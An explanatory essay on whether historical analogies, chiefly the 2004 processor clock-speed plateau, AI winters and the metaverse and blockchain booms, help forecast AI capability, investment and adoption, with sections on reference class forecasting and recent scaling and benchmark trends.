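# Historical analogies for AI progress: the processor power wall, the AI winters, and the metaverse and blockchain booms

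## What does it mean to forecast AI from a past technology?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a comparison with an earlier technology. The forecaster points to features that AI shares with a technology whose history is known, and infers that AI will develop in the same way. This kind of inference, from one or a few past cases to a new one, is an analogy. Three analogies are especially common among people who doubt that the current AI boom will last.

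Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second, rose for decades until about 2004, when the heat from faster chips stopped the increase. People cite this plateau to support the forecast that AI capability will stall.

Another analogy comes from AI's own history. Funding for AI research and confidence in the field fell sharply in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, in periods now called AI winters. By this analogy, funding will collapse again.

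The metaverse is a set of shared virtual worlds that people enter through a headset or a screen. Blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and it is the basis of cryptocurrencies. Both attracted large investments and ambitious promises, but everyday use of them stayed far below what was promised. Forecasting AI from these booms means predicting that its use will likewise never match what its sellers promise.

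Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026) is a recent example of the metaverse comparison. The essay groups AI with the metaverse and crypto as futures that "so-called visionaries" and their investors have sold to the public. It opens with the excitement in 2001 over the Segway scooter, then still a secret invention codenamed Ginger, which Steve Jobs thought would be "as big a deal as the PC".

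Recent falls in share prices have made such forecasts more topical. On 25 November 2026 the Nasdaq-100 share index briefly stood 20% below its 6 October record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), and shares in the AI developer Anthropic traded 11% below their listing price of a week earlier. Falling share prices are evidence about what investors expect to earn, but much weaker evidence about what AI systems can do or how many people use them.

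### Capability, investment and adoption

Each of the three forecasts concerns a different quantity. The clock-speed comparison is about capability, or what AI systems can do. The AI winters comparison is mainly about investment, the money that goes into building and running AI systems. The metaverse and blockchain comparison is mainly about adoption, or how much people and firms use AI systems.

Investment, adoption and capability can move in different directions, as they did in 2022. Global private investment in AI fell by 26.7% to $91.9 billion, the first yearly fall in a decade, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023), an annual survey of the field. *2023 AI Index report released* (Smith, 2023) notes from the same survey that the share of companies using AI had more than doubled since 2017 but had levelled off in recent years. Capability still rose, so the fall in investment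 did not mean that the technology had run out of room to improve. *The Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (Boston) lists among that year's results AI models that helped with hydrogen fusion, made matrix calculations more efficient and generated new antibodies. The chatbot ChatGPT was released that November.

Even a single quantity can appear to rise or fall depending on the periods compared. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, gives global AI funding as $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, and concludes that the trend is steeply downward. These add up to $495.5 billion. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reports the same total, from the data firm CB Insights, and adds that it is 2.8 times the figure for the first nine months of 2025.

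Much of the quarterly fall also seems to come from the timing of a few very large deals. Over the nine months, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, nearly all of it before July. By a rough calculation from Kommersant's figures, the rest of the field raised about $90 billion in each of the three quarters.

Share prices and fundraising can also move in different directions. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $91 billion in its stock market debut in the middle of the November sell-off. Revenue is a rough indicator of adoption. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. That is a halt in growth at one company, and NDTV Profit cautions that it does not show a collapse in demand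 for AI.

Some of the more pessimistic forecasters distinguish AI's technical progress from its financial returns. Minevich expects the technology to keep advancing while the financing fails, and compares AI with the fibre-optic cables of the late 1990s, when many of the companies that had paid for the cables failed but the internet survived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that even if the systems improve, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested in them. Both arguments could be right even if AI capabilities keep improving, so they give little reason to expect capabilities to stall.

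### How developers raise and measure capability

Investment affects AI capability over time because it pays for computation, which is one of the main things that makes AI systems better. The present boom centres on language models, which produce text and computer code piece by piece. Their training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers increase it by using more or better chips, or by running them for longer.

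After pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math or programming exercises, and writes out its working. Training then strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers.

Inference scaling means using more computation when someone runs the model. The model might write out longer reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers so that a program can pick the best. The developer pays for training once, but the extra computation costs money every time the model runs.

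The difference matters to any claim that AI has "hit a wall", because one source of improvement can weaken while another grows. In December 2024, Willison (2024), a programmer who follows language models closely, summarised an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl about such a change of opinion. According to the essay, no laboratory had made a convincing leap since OpenAI's GPT-4, and many people had concluded that larger models and more training data no longer helped much and had turned their attention to inference scaling.

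*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, argues that funding cannot sustain the present growth of pretraining compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase would take until about 2050. The essay also raises the possibility that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, in which case it could not make up for slower pretraining.

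Researchers often track AI capability over time using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. To estimate the horizon, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the model the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but does not necessarily work for two hours itself. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon for the same model.

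### The inside view and the outside view

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts AI progress from AI's costs, supply of text, and training methods. Forecasting from the details of the case at hand is called the inside view. The outside view leaves most of those details aside and starts from how similar cases turned out.

Daniel Kahneman, who drew this distinction with Amos Tversky, came to it through a failure of his own. He recounts in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'* that in the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school course in judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked every member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers were all between one and a half and two and a half years.

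He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, but he now estimated that about 40% of such teams had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average among them. The team argued for a few minutes and carried on as before. It finished eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook.

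Fox's other teams are a reference class, which is a set of past cases, chosen by a stated rule, whose outcomes are used to predict a new case. The rule here was roughly "teams that developed a curriculum from scratch, at a comparable stage". The 40% is a base rate, the share of cases in the reference class that had a given outcome. Kahneman calls a forecast from the class alone a baseline prediction, and treats it as an anchor for adjustment. For example, if all you know about a woman is that she is from New York, your best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team, your guess should go up. Fox's "below average" called for the same sort of adjustment, toward a worse forecast for the team.

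Kahneman argues that ignoring the details helps because a plan can fail in many ways, each too unlikely for anyone to put in the plan. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies delayed his own team. The record of earlier teams already included the effect of such events, though nobody had foreseen any one of them. He adds that the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years was a fluke and is no evidence for the method. Fox was also working from memory, and Kahneman never states in the story how many teams Fox had in mind.

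### Three steps from a class to a forecast

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turns the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting and applies it to large transport projects.

1. Choose the class. It has to be broad enough for its statistics to mean something and narrow enough for its members to be truly comparable with the new case.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. For rail projects, Flyvbjerg's data show costs that exceeded the forecast by 44.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 38.4 points. Passenger numbers came in 51.4% below forecast on average, and 40% of the projects missed their passenger forecast by more than 60%.
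3. Place the new case in that distribution, which gives its most likely outcome and a range around it.

The last step leaves room for judgement, and there is a rule for how much. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes an example from Dan Lovallo and Kahneman. A film studio expects a new film to sell $95 million worth of tickets, while comparable films averaged $40 million. The studio's predictions correlate with results at 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The less reliable the predictions, the further the estimate should move toward the average, which gives 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40), or $73 million. (The printed example arrives at $62 million. Its formula applies the 0.6 to the wrong part of the gap, so that a studio with a perfect record would have to throw its own estimate away.)

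Flyvbjerg finds the outside view most useful for projects that are new to the people planning them but rely on familiar technology. He concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for "new and unfamiliar technologies", and that past cases may not predict outcomes more extreme than any on record. Both reservations apply to AI. In a 2023 interview that Conversable Economist reproduces, Kahneman suggested consulting several reference classes when none is obvious, and thinking harder if their statistics disagree.

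### When a comparison is only an analogy

Rail projects suit this treatment because there are many of them and they are similar. Comparisons between AI and earlier technologies seldom have either advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has proposed a test: if the new case differs from the past examples more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is making an analogy, not using a reference class. He gives the example of predicting how late a person will be with Christmas presents this year from how late they were in past years, which is a proper use of a reference class. He contrasts this with picking a handful of "relevant" historical events that all ended alike and claiming that a further event belongs among them.

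Kahneman's team passes the test easily, because it was one more group writing a new course. The metaverse, a kind of place to meet and play, has very little in common with blockchain, a way of keeping records. AI may well differ from each of them no more than they differ from each other, in which case the pair would pass as a reference class. It would still be a poor one, because two such different cases give hardly any idea of what to expect from a third. A reference class must therefore also meet Flyvbjerg's demand for sufficient size and similarity. The test is also less sharp than Yudkowsky's wording suggests, because there is no agreed measure of how much two technologies differ. Even the assumption that this Christmas will resemble earlier ones is a judgement, though a far easier one.

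The test cannot be applied to a single episode, because there are no others to compare it with. The end of rising clock speeds is one episode, so it provides an analogy but no base rate. Treating it as a class of one would put the rate of plateaus at 100%, which nobody believes. If a forecaster starts by treating every rate of plateaus from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then observes one technology that reached a plateau, the 95% range for the true rate still runs from about 16% to about 99%. Even this assumes that the forecaster chose the technology at random, whereas people who cite clock speeds usually chose them because they stopped rising.

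An analogy can still tell us about causes. The value of comparing AI to processor clock speeds depends on why clock speeds stopped rising. If the cause has a counterpart in the way AI systems improve, that would be a reason to expect similar trouble for AI, even if no other technology had ever stalled.

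## Why did processor clock speeds stop rising around 2004, and what kept improving?

Processor clock speeds stopped rising because chips had become too hot. A processor contains millions of tiny electrical switches called transistors. For decades, each new generation of transistors was smaller and faster than the last and used less power. Transistors kept shrinking after 2004, but their voltage could no longer fall with their size, so a faster clock produced more heat than an ordinary computer could remove. Several other measures of computing continued to improve.

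### Dennard scaling

A short formula gives the heat from a switching transistor:

P = C × V² × f

P is power, V is voltage and f is clock speed. C is capacitance, the electric charge that the transistor and its wiring hold per volt. Each time the transistor switches on and off again, charge flows in and out, and C × V² of energy turns into heat. Power is this energy multiplied by the number of cycles per second.

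Now suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor by a factor k, and lower its voltage by k too. Capacitance depends on the transistor's area divided by the thickness of its insulating layer. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. The smaller transistor also switches k times faster, which allows the clock speed to rise by k. Its power is then:

(C/k) × (V/k)² × (k × f) = P/k²

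Each transistor uses 1/k² as much power, and k² times as many fit into the same area, so the power per unit of area stays the same. This rule is called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) concluded that a chip could hold many more circuits and leave the cooling problem "essentially unchanged". They also tested the rule by building a transistor with k = 5. Its electrical behaviour closely matched that of the full-sized version once they divided the voltages and currents by five.

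The result is very different if the voltage stays fixed.

| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 |
| Clock speed | k | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² |

Each generation usually shrank every dimension by 30% (Borkar, 1999, *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*), which makes k about 1.43 and k² about 2. With a fixed voltage, power per unit of area therefore about doubles every generation and is about 35 times as high after five. If the clock speed is also held constant, power per unit of area still rises, but only by a factor of k per generation.

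Chipmakers followed Dennard's rule only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reports that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Chipmakers could keep the voltage that high because they had switched to CMOS, a circuit design that cut a processor's power roughly tenfold. The voltage then fell in step with transistor size for several generations.

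Even so, power per unit of area rose about thirtyfold between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, in large part because clock speeds rose faster than transistors improved. Dennard scaling alone should have raised clock speeds by 43% per generation, but Borkar found that they had doubled. Designers gained the extra speed by using faster circuit designs and by dividing the processor's work into shorter steps, so that fewer transistors had to switch one after another within each cycle. Shortening the steps has a limit, because a step that is too short does nothing useful.

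### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes its threshold voltage. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slower, because less voltage is left to drive it. Chipmakers therefore had to lower both to keep the speed gains.

But a transistor below its threshold voltage still leaks a small current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In Borkar's article, a transistor of the late 1990s has a threshold of 450 millivolts, and at 30°C each 80-millivolt drop in the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten. Dennard scaling would require lowering the threshold by 30%, or 135 millivolts, which raises the leakage almost fiftyfold.

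Borkar assumed a gentler reduction of 15% per generation, with leakage per unit of transistor width rising fivefold. Each new chip also had about 50% more total transistor width, so its leakage current rose about 7.5 times. Because the supply voltage fell, he expected the power lost to leakage to rise about fivefold each generation, while the power used for switching stayed level.

Shrinking the transistor does not help, because the rate at which leakage current falls as the gate voltage drops below the threshold depends on temperature, not size. Dennard and colleagues pointed this out in 1974. They noted that the scaling rule would hold here too if the absolute operating temperature were divided by k, but that this would upset other parts of the scaling. It would also have been impractical, because for k = 5 a chip designed for room temperature would have to run at about −213°C.

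According to ACM Queue's *Getting Gigascale Chips* (2003), leakage was close to half of a chip's power use by October 2003, and beyond that point lowering the supply voltage further made no sense. Horowitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating the supply and threshold voltages as a trade-off between speed and energy. They find that in the best designs, leakage is about 30% of the power used for switching. Once designers had reached that balance, lowering the threshold voltage would have added more leakage power than it saved elsewhere. The 130-nanometre generation was in production by the early 2000s, and from that generation onward the supply voltage fell slowly, if at all.

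The remaining constraint was cooling. The course notes *The Power Wall* show clock speed and power rising together over nine generations of Intel processors and then levelling off at the practical limit for cooling mass-market chips. This limit held for ordinary computers, although a buyer willing to pay for elaborate cooling could run a chip faster.

### How Intel gave up the race for speed

Intel had built its business around clock speed. Its Pentium 4, launched in 2000, divided the work into an unusually large number of short steps so that the clock could keep rising. The New York Times (2002) reported that the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 2.2 GHz, that some internal portions ran at twice that speed, and that Intel's engineers said an experimental version of those portions had reached 10 GHz. People often recall that Intel forecast processors of 10 GHz and more, but this report described a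 laboratory result for one part of a chip, which is little evidence of when a whole processor could run at that speed in ordinary use.

On 7 May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related chip for servers. Tejas had been due in 2005 (Burt 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). Intel planned instead to bring forward its dual-core processors, which put two complete processing units, or cores, on one piece of silicon. An Intel spokesperson quoted by Semiconductor Digest (2004) described the decision as "reprioritizing our resources" and did not blame heat. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and to trouble making high-speed chips with the new 90-nanometre process.

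Intel was more direct later that month, when The New York Times reported that the company had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". In the same report, summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), IBM's Bernard Meyerson said, "Classical scaling is dead".

A popular figure for the power draw of Tejas is doubtful. KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall* repeats a January 2004 report that an early sample drew about 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz. According to doc.surf's *Tejas and Jayhawk*, that sample was really an existing Pentium 4, and working samples of Tejas may never have existed. The argument that heat stopped clock speeds from rising does not depend on this figure.

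The 4 GHz chip that Intel is known for abandoning was a faster version of the existing Pentium 4, not Tejas. It was due by the end of 2004. Intel postponed it in August to early 2005, and by October the press was reporting that Intel had dropped it, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). Intel's fastest processor then ran at 3.6 GHz, and the Pentium 4 line never got past 3.8 GHz.

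### Several cores instead of one fast one

The formula for power also shows why two slower cores were attractive. A core that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage. If both clock speed and voltage fall by 20%, power falls to 0.8 × 0.8² of its former level, or about 51%. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and can together do up to 1.6 times as much work. (This ignores leakage, and assumes that voltage can fall in proportion to speed.)

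KubeDojo notes that in 1996 a Stanford group under Kunle Olukotun had argued for putting several processors on one chip, and that IBM sold a dual-core server chip in 2001. Intel and its rival AMD brought dual-core chips to desktop computers in 2005.

This was unwelcome to programmers because most programs carried out one sequence of instructions, which a second core did not speed up. *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2005) gave the problem its best-known name. The free lunch was the extra speed that old programs had gained from every new processor without any work by their programmers. Programmers would now have to divide the work among cores themselves.

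Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that they can gain. If a share p of a program's work can be divided among n cores, and the rest must run in sequence, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a program takes 100 minutes on one core and 95% of that work can run in parallel, 16 cores cut the parallel part to 95/16, or about 5.9 minutes. The other 5 minutes do not shrink, so the program finishes in about 10.9 minutes, which is about 9.1 times faster rather than 16. With 64 cores the speedup is only about 15, and no number of cores can bring it above 20. A program that is only half parallel runs 1.9 times faster on 16 cores.

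Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. When people use a bigger machine to tackle a bigger problem, the parallel part of the work often grows much more than the rest, so the extra cores help more.

### What happened to each measure after 2004

**Clock speed** almost completely stopped rising. In Borkar's data, it had doubled every generation, which he took to be every two to three years. Ten more years at that rate would have taken it from 3.6 GHz in 2004 to between 36 and 115 GHz. Intel's fastest mainstream desktop chip of 2014 ran at 4 GHz, or 4.4 GHz in short bursts, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of 8 to 26 even compared with the burst speed.

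A forecaster who looked only at the most recent years would have done worse. A shorter version of Sutter's article, published by Dr. Dobb's, said that processors should already have been at 10 GHz according to the trend before 2003. To get there from the 2 GHz that Intel reached in August 2001, clock speeds would have had to double roughly every 18 months. Extending that rate from 2004 to 2014 gives more than 350 GHz.

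**Single-thread performance** is the speed at which a processor runs one sequence of instructions. It depends on both clock speed and how much work the processor does per cycle, so it could keep rising after clock speeds stopped. For example, Intel launched its Core 2 chips in 2006. A dual-core model at 3 GHz drew at most 65 watts, against 84 watts for a single-core Pentium 4 at 2.8 GHz, and did markedly more work per cycle. Sutter had expected single-threaded programs to gain little except from larger caches (the fast memory on the chip itself), which was somewhat too pessimistic for the first few years. But Hennessy (2026), in *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, says general-purpose processors "flatlined" around 2012.

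**Transistor counts** kept growing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it doesn't cover how fast they switch. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors, and Intel's largest server chips of 2008 had 1.9 billion, though comparing different classes of product somewhat exaggerates the pace. However, the price per transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to the magazine Asterisk.

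**Total throughput**, the work that all the cores on a chip can do together, rose as manufacturers added cores, but some programs benefited more than others. A web server handling thousands of separate requests could use nearly all of the added capacity, while a program in which each step depended on the previous one could use hardly any.

Graphics processors gained the most. They were designed to calculate many points of an image at once, so they already had many simple units working in parallel. According to Asterisk, their peak arithmetic speed doubled roughly every two years. Asterisk also reports that peak computing speed rose 90,000-fold over 20 years, which would mean doubling about every 15 months, so the exact rate depends on which chips and kinds of arithmetic are included. Over the same 20 years, the rate at which memory could supply chips with data rose only 30-fold.

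Specialised chips could improve under the same limits on heat because they waste less energy. By Hennessy's figures, a general-purpose processor uses 20 to 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to manage each instruction, while a 16-bit multiplication uses about 1.1. A chip that performs thousands of multiplications per instruction therefore uses much less overhead energy for each one. The peak speed of Google's TPU, a chip made for the arithmetic of neural networks, rose from 46 trillion operations per second in its second generation to 2,300 trillion in its seventh. Part of the increase comes from putting more silicon into each package, and Hennessy warns that performance per watt has improved more slowly than raw performance.

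### Who foresaw the limit?

The leveling off could not be predicted from the trend alone. In early 2002 the press was reporting that chip speeds were doubling in less than 18 months, and about a year later they leveled off.

The people who did foresee the problem reasoned mainly from physics. In 1974, 30 years before clock speeds stopped rising, Dennard and colleagues identified the quantity that would not scale, but they saw it mainly as a concern for memory chips and did not try to predict when it would matter for processors.

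Borkar, who directed Intel's Circuit Research Laboratory, used physics to calculate how much heat processors would produce if clock speeds kept doubling and chips kept growing. The successor to a 100-watt processor from 1999 would use about 2,000 watts in 2010, or 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling. Chips already used more power per unit of area than a kitchen hot plate. Extending the trend was useful because the absurd result showed that at least one of the assumptions had to fail. A second paper from the same year, De and Borkar (1999), *Technology and design challenges for low power and high performance [microprocessors]*, named leakage among the main obstacles and traced these obstacles to "fundamental device physics".

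Even Borkar did not predict that clock speeds would stop rising. He mentioned lower frequency as one way to save power, but he mainly recommended limiting chip size and continuing to lower the voltage. He thought a small chip could stay near 100 watts if designers did both. Within a few years the voltage stopped falling, and clock speeds stopped rising too. Intel had launched the Pentium 4 the year after his warning, with a design that depended on ever higher clock speeds.

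## Does the clock-speed plateau suggest that AI progress will stall?

The plateau in clock speeds is a reason to expect that any single way of improving AI will eventually stop producing gains. It is a much weaker reason to expect AI progress as a whole to stall, because computing kept improving by other means after 2004. In 2024, some writers drew the first lesson and others drew the second, and results since then partly test both.

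### Two lessons from the same plateau

In an online thread in May 2024, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cited clock speeds as a trend that had suddenly flattened, and guessed that AI scaling had already basically run out. Scaling means improving language models by making them larger and training them on more text with more computation. His guess did not cover other ways of improving AI.

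Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also used the comparison in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, and wrote that chipmakers had decided to stop competing on clock speed. A reader rightly objected in the comments that the cause was the end of Dennard scaling. The difference matters because companies can't reverse a physical limit the way they can reverse a business decision.

The argument over AI scaling grew in late 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and probably the best-known advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery".

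In *Scaling Laws* (December 2024), Patel, Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, drew an optimistic lesson from the clock-speed plateau. They argued that anyone who judged processors mainly by clock speed would think computing had made no progress since the mid-2000s, even though manufacturers had moved on to multiple cores and other methods. In their view, people who judged AI by pretraining alone were making the same mistake. They expected developers to "stack" several sources of improvement, so that the total would keep rising while pretraining became only one part of it.

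This account overstates how much processors improved. Work that programmers could divide among many cores kept getting faster, but the speed of a single sequence of instructions rose more slowly and flattened around 2012. If AI took the same course, it would keep improving quickly at some tasks and slowly at others.

Narayanan was also more cautious by then. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, he, Ströbl and Kapoor called it premature to declare model scaling dead. They thought "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4-class models, which had already used most of the readily available data. But nobody outside the companies knew whether developers had tried the remaining ideas, such as training on YouTube videos rather than their transcripts. Developers might have held back larger models because the results were disappointing, or because of technical failures in training runs spread over several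 data centres.

The essay also advised readers not to defer to company insiders on this question. Sutskever had an incentive to promote scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money. By late 2024 he led a start-up with much less capital, which gave him an incentive to tell investors that scale was no longer enough.

### Matching the parts of the comparison

Whether the plateau tells us anything about AI depends on how well the causes correspond.

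| Processors | Language models |
|---|---|
| Clock speed | Computation used in pretraining |
| Heat | Scarce training text and rising cost |
| Extra cores | Inference scaling and reinforcement learning |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks whose answers a computer cannot check |

Clock speed and pretraining compute were both convenient headline numbers that tracked performance for years. But unlike clock speed, which is a property of the finished chip, compute is an input to training. After 2004, no chipmaker could offer an ordinary desktop processor at 10 GHz. A developer with enough money can still train a model with ten times as much compute as the last one, but has to decide whether the result would be worth the price.

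Clock speed also gave different returns from AI scaling. Doubling it could nearly double the speed of a program. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI had historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT. Each further step in scaling AI has always multiplied the cost, so rising costs alone do not show that scaling has stopped working.

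**Heat** corresponds to the limited supply of text and the cost of computation. Patel and colleagues accept that developers have used up good sources such as textbooks, and that text on the internet grows more slowly than the computation available to process it. But these limits vary more between developers than heat did between makers of desktop chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Meta alone has about 100 times as much data as the public internet, although it may not be legally allowed to use all of it. Developers can also use existing models to write new training material. Such substitutes cost money and may improve a model less, so progress will probably become gradually more expensive.

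The limit that cost places on AI development also depends on what investors believe. A processor overheats regardless of its maker's share price, but an AI developer can lose funding if investors lose confidence, or gain more if a product sells well.

Extra cores correspond to inference scaling and reinforcement learning, which gave developers other ways to use computation. Producing many answers at once and picking the best closely resembles dividing work among cores. Longer reasoning is a worse match because each step depends on the one before, and extra cores could not speed up that kind of work.

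Both changes also required other people to adapt. Old programs gained little from a second core until programmers rewrote them. In December 2024, reasoning models had a similar problem when used in agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line. Narayanan and colleagues tested how well agents could reproduce research using the code published with it. The best agent scored 38% with an ordinary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 24% with o1-mini, a small reasoning model. The researchers suspected that programmers had designed the agents around ordinary models, and that developers had not yet trained reasoning models to use tools. They expected both problems to be fairly easy to solve.

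Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that extra cores cannot speed up limits the gain for the whole job. The closest equivalent in AI is work whose answers a computer cannot check. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and choosing among many answers both require some way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Narayanan and colleagues therefore expected inference scaling to help much more with mathematics and programming than with writing or translation. Early results for OpenAI's o1 fitted this expectation, with large gains on mathematics and physics exams, smaller gains in biology, and almost none in English.

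An unreliable checker also limits the accuracy that repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, and that a program accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the program accepts 100 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so only 69% of the accepted answers are correct. Running the model until the program accepts an answer will not raise that figure, however much computation the developer uses. For a harder problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts, the figure is about 17%. Narayanan and colleagues found that, with a slightly imperfect checker, performance in many realistic programming settings peaked and then began to fall after about ten attempts.

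The match with Amdahl's law is still loose, because the law assumes a job whose parts are fixed. Developers can make more tasks checkable, as Meta did by having one model grade another's code when a computer could not simply run it. A model's weakness at writing also does not matter to someone who only wants code. The law fits better when a job includes both work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. If AI did half of an employee's work instantly and could not help with the rest, the employee would finish at most twice as fast.

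### What happened after the 2024 dispute

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Until then, according to Epoch AI, most developers had used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for all later stages combined. The later stages used so little that developers could expand them enormously before total computation changed much.

This seems to explain why OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less computation than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less, though the exact amounts are uncertain. In its illustrative example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could use the new reasoning methods to reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total. OpenAI could have applied these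 methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the necessary experiments would have taken too long while Anthropic was ahead in programming.

Pretraining had not stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Since Meta built them at about the same time, most of the difference in their performance should come from scale. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and it did at least as well as the pattern across the Llama models predicts. It disappointed for other reasons. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

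Narayanan's guess about scaling was partly right. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. But developers slowed down mainly because other methods gave them more for their money. Their reason is closer to the business decision that Narayanan and Kapoor mistakenly blamed for the clock-speed plateau than to overheating. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to reverse course and use more training compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5.

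Training compute is also hard to measure. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but kept it private and used it to produce training material for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, the compute used to train Sonnet is only part of the compute behind its abilities.

The best available measure of overall capability shows no plateau. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability together, using results from models tested on several of the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

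| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later comparison, it found a rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The lower rate is a rough guide to how fast AI would have progressed without the new methods, but it is probably an underestimate because developers had moved much of their effort to reasoning models.

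If the best score had risen by 6 points a year from GPT-5, it would have been about 158 in November 2026. At 14 points a year, it would have been about 168. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Differences of a few points may not mean much, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and has adopted a new statistical method, described in Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. These changes seem too small to explain the 16-point gap between the slowest projection and the actual score.

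The index is biased because every benchmark needs answers that someone can score. This leaves out much of the work that reasoning training should help least. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that benchmark scores correlate well even across different subjects, which suggests that progress is fairly broad, at least among subjects with tests.

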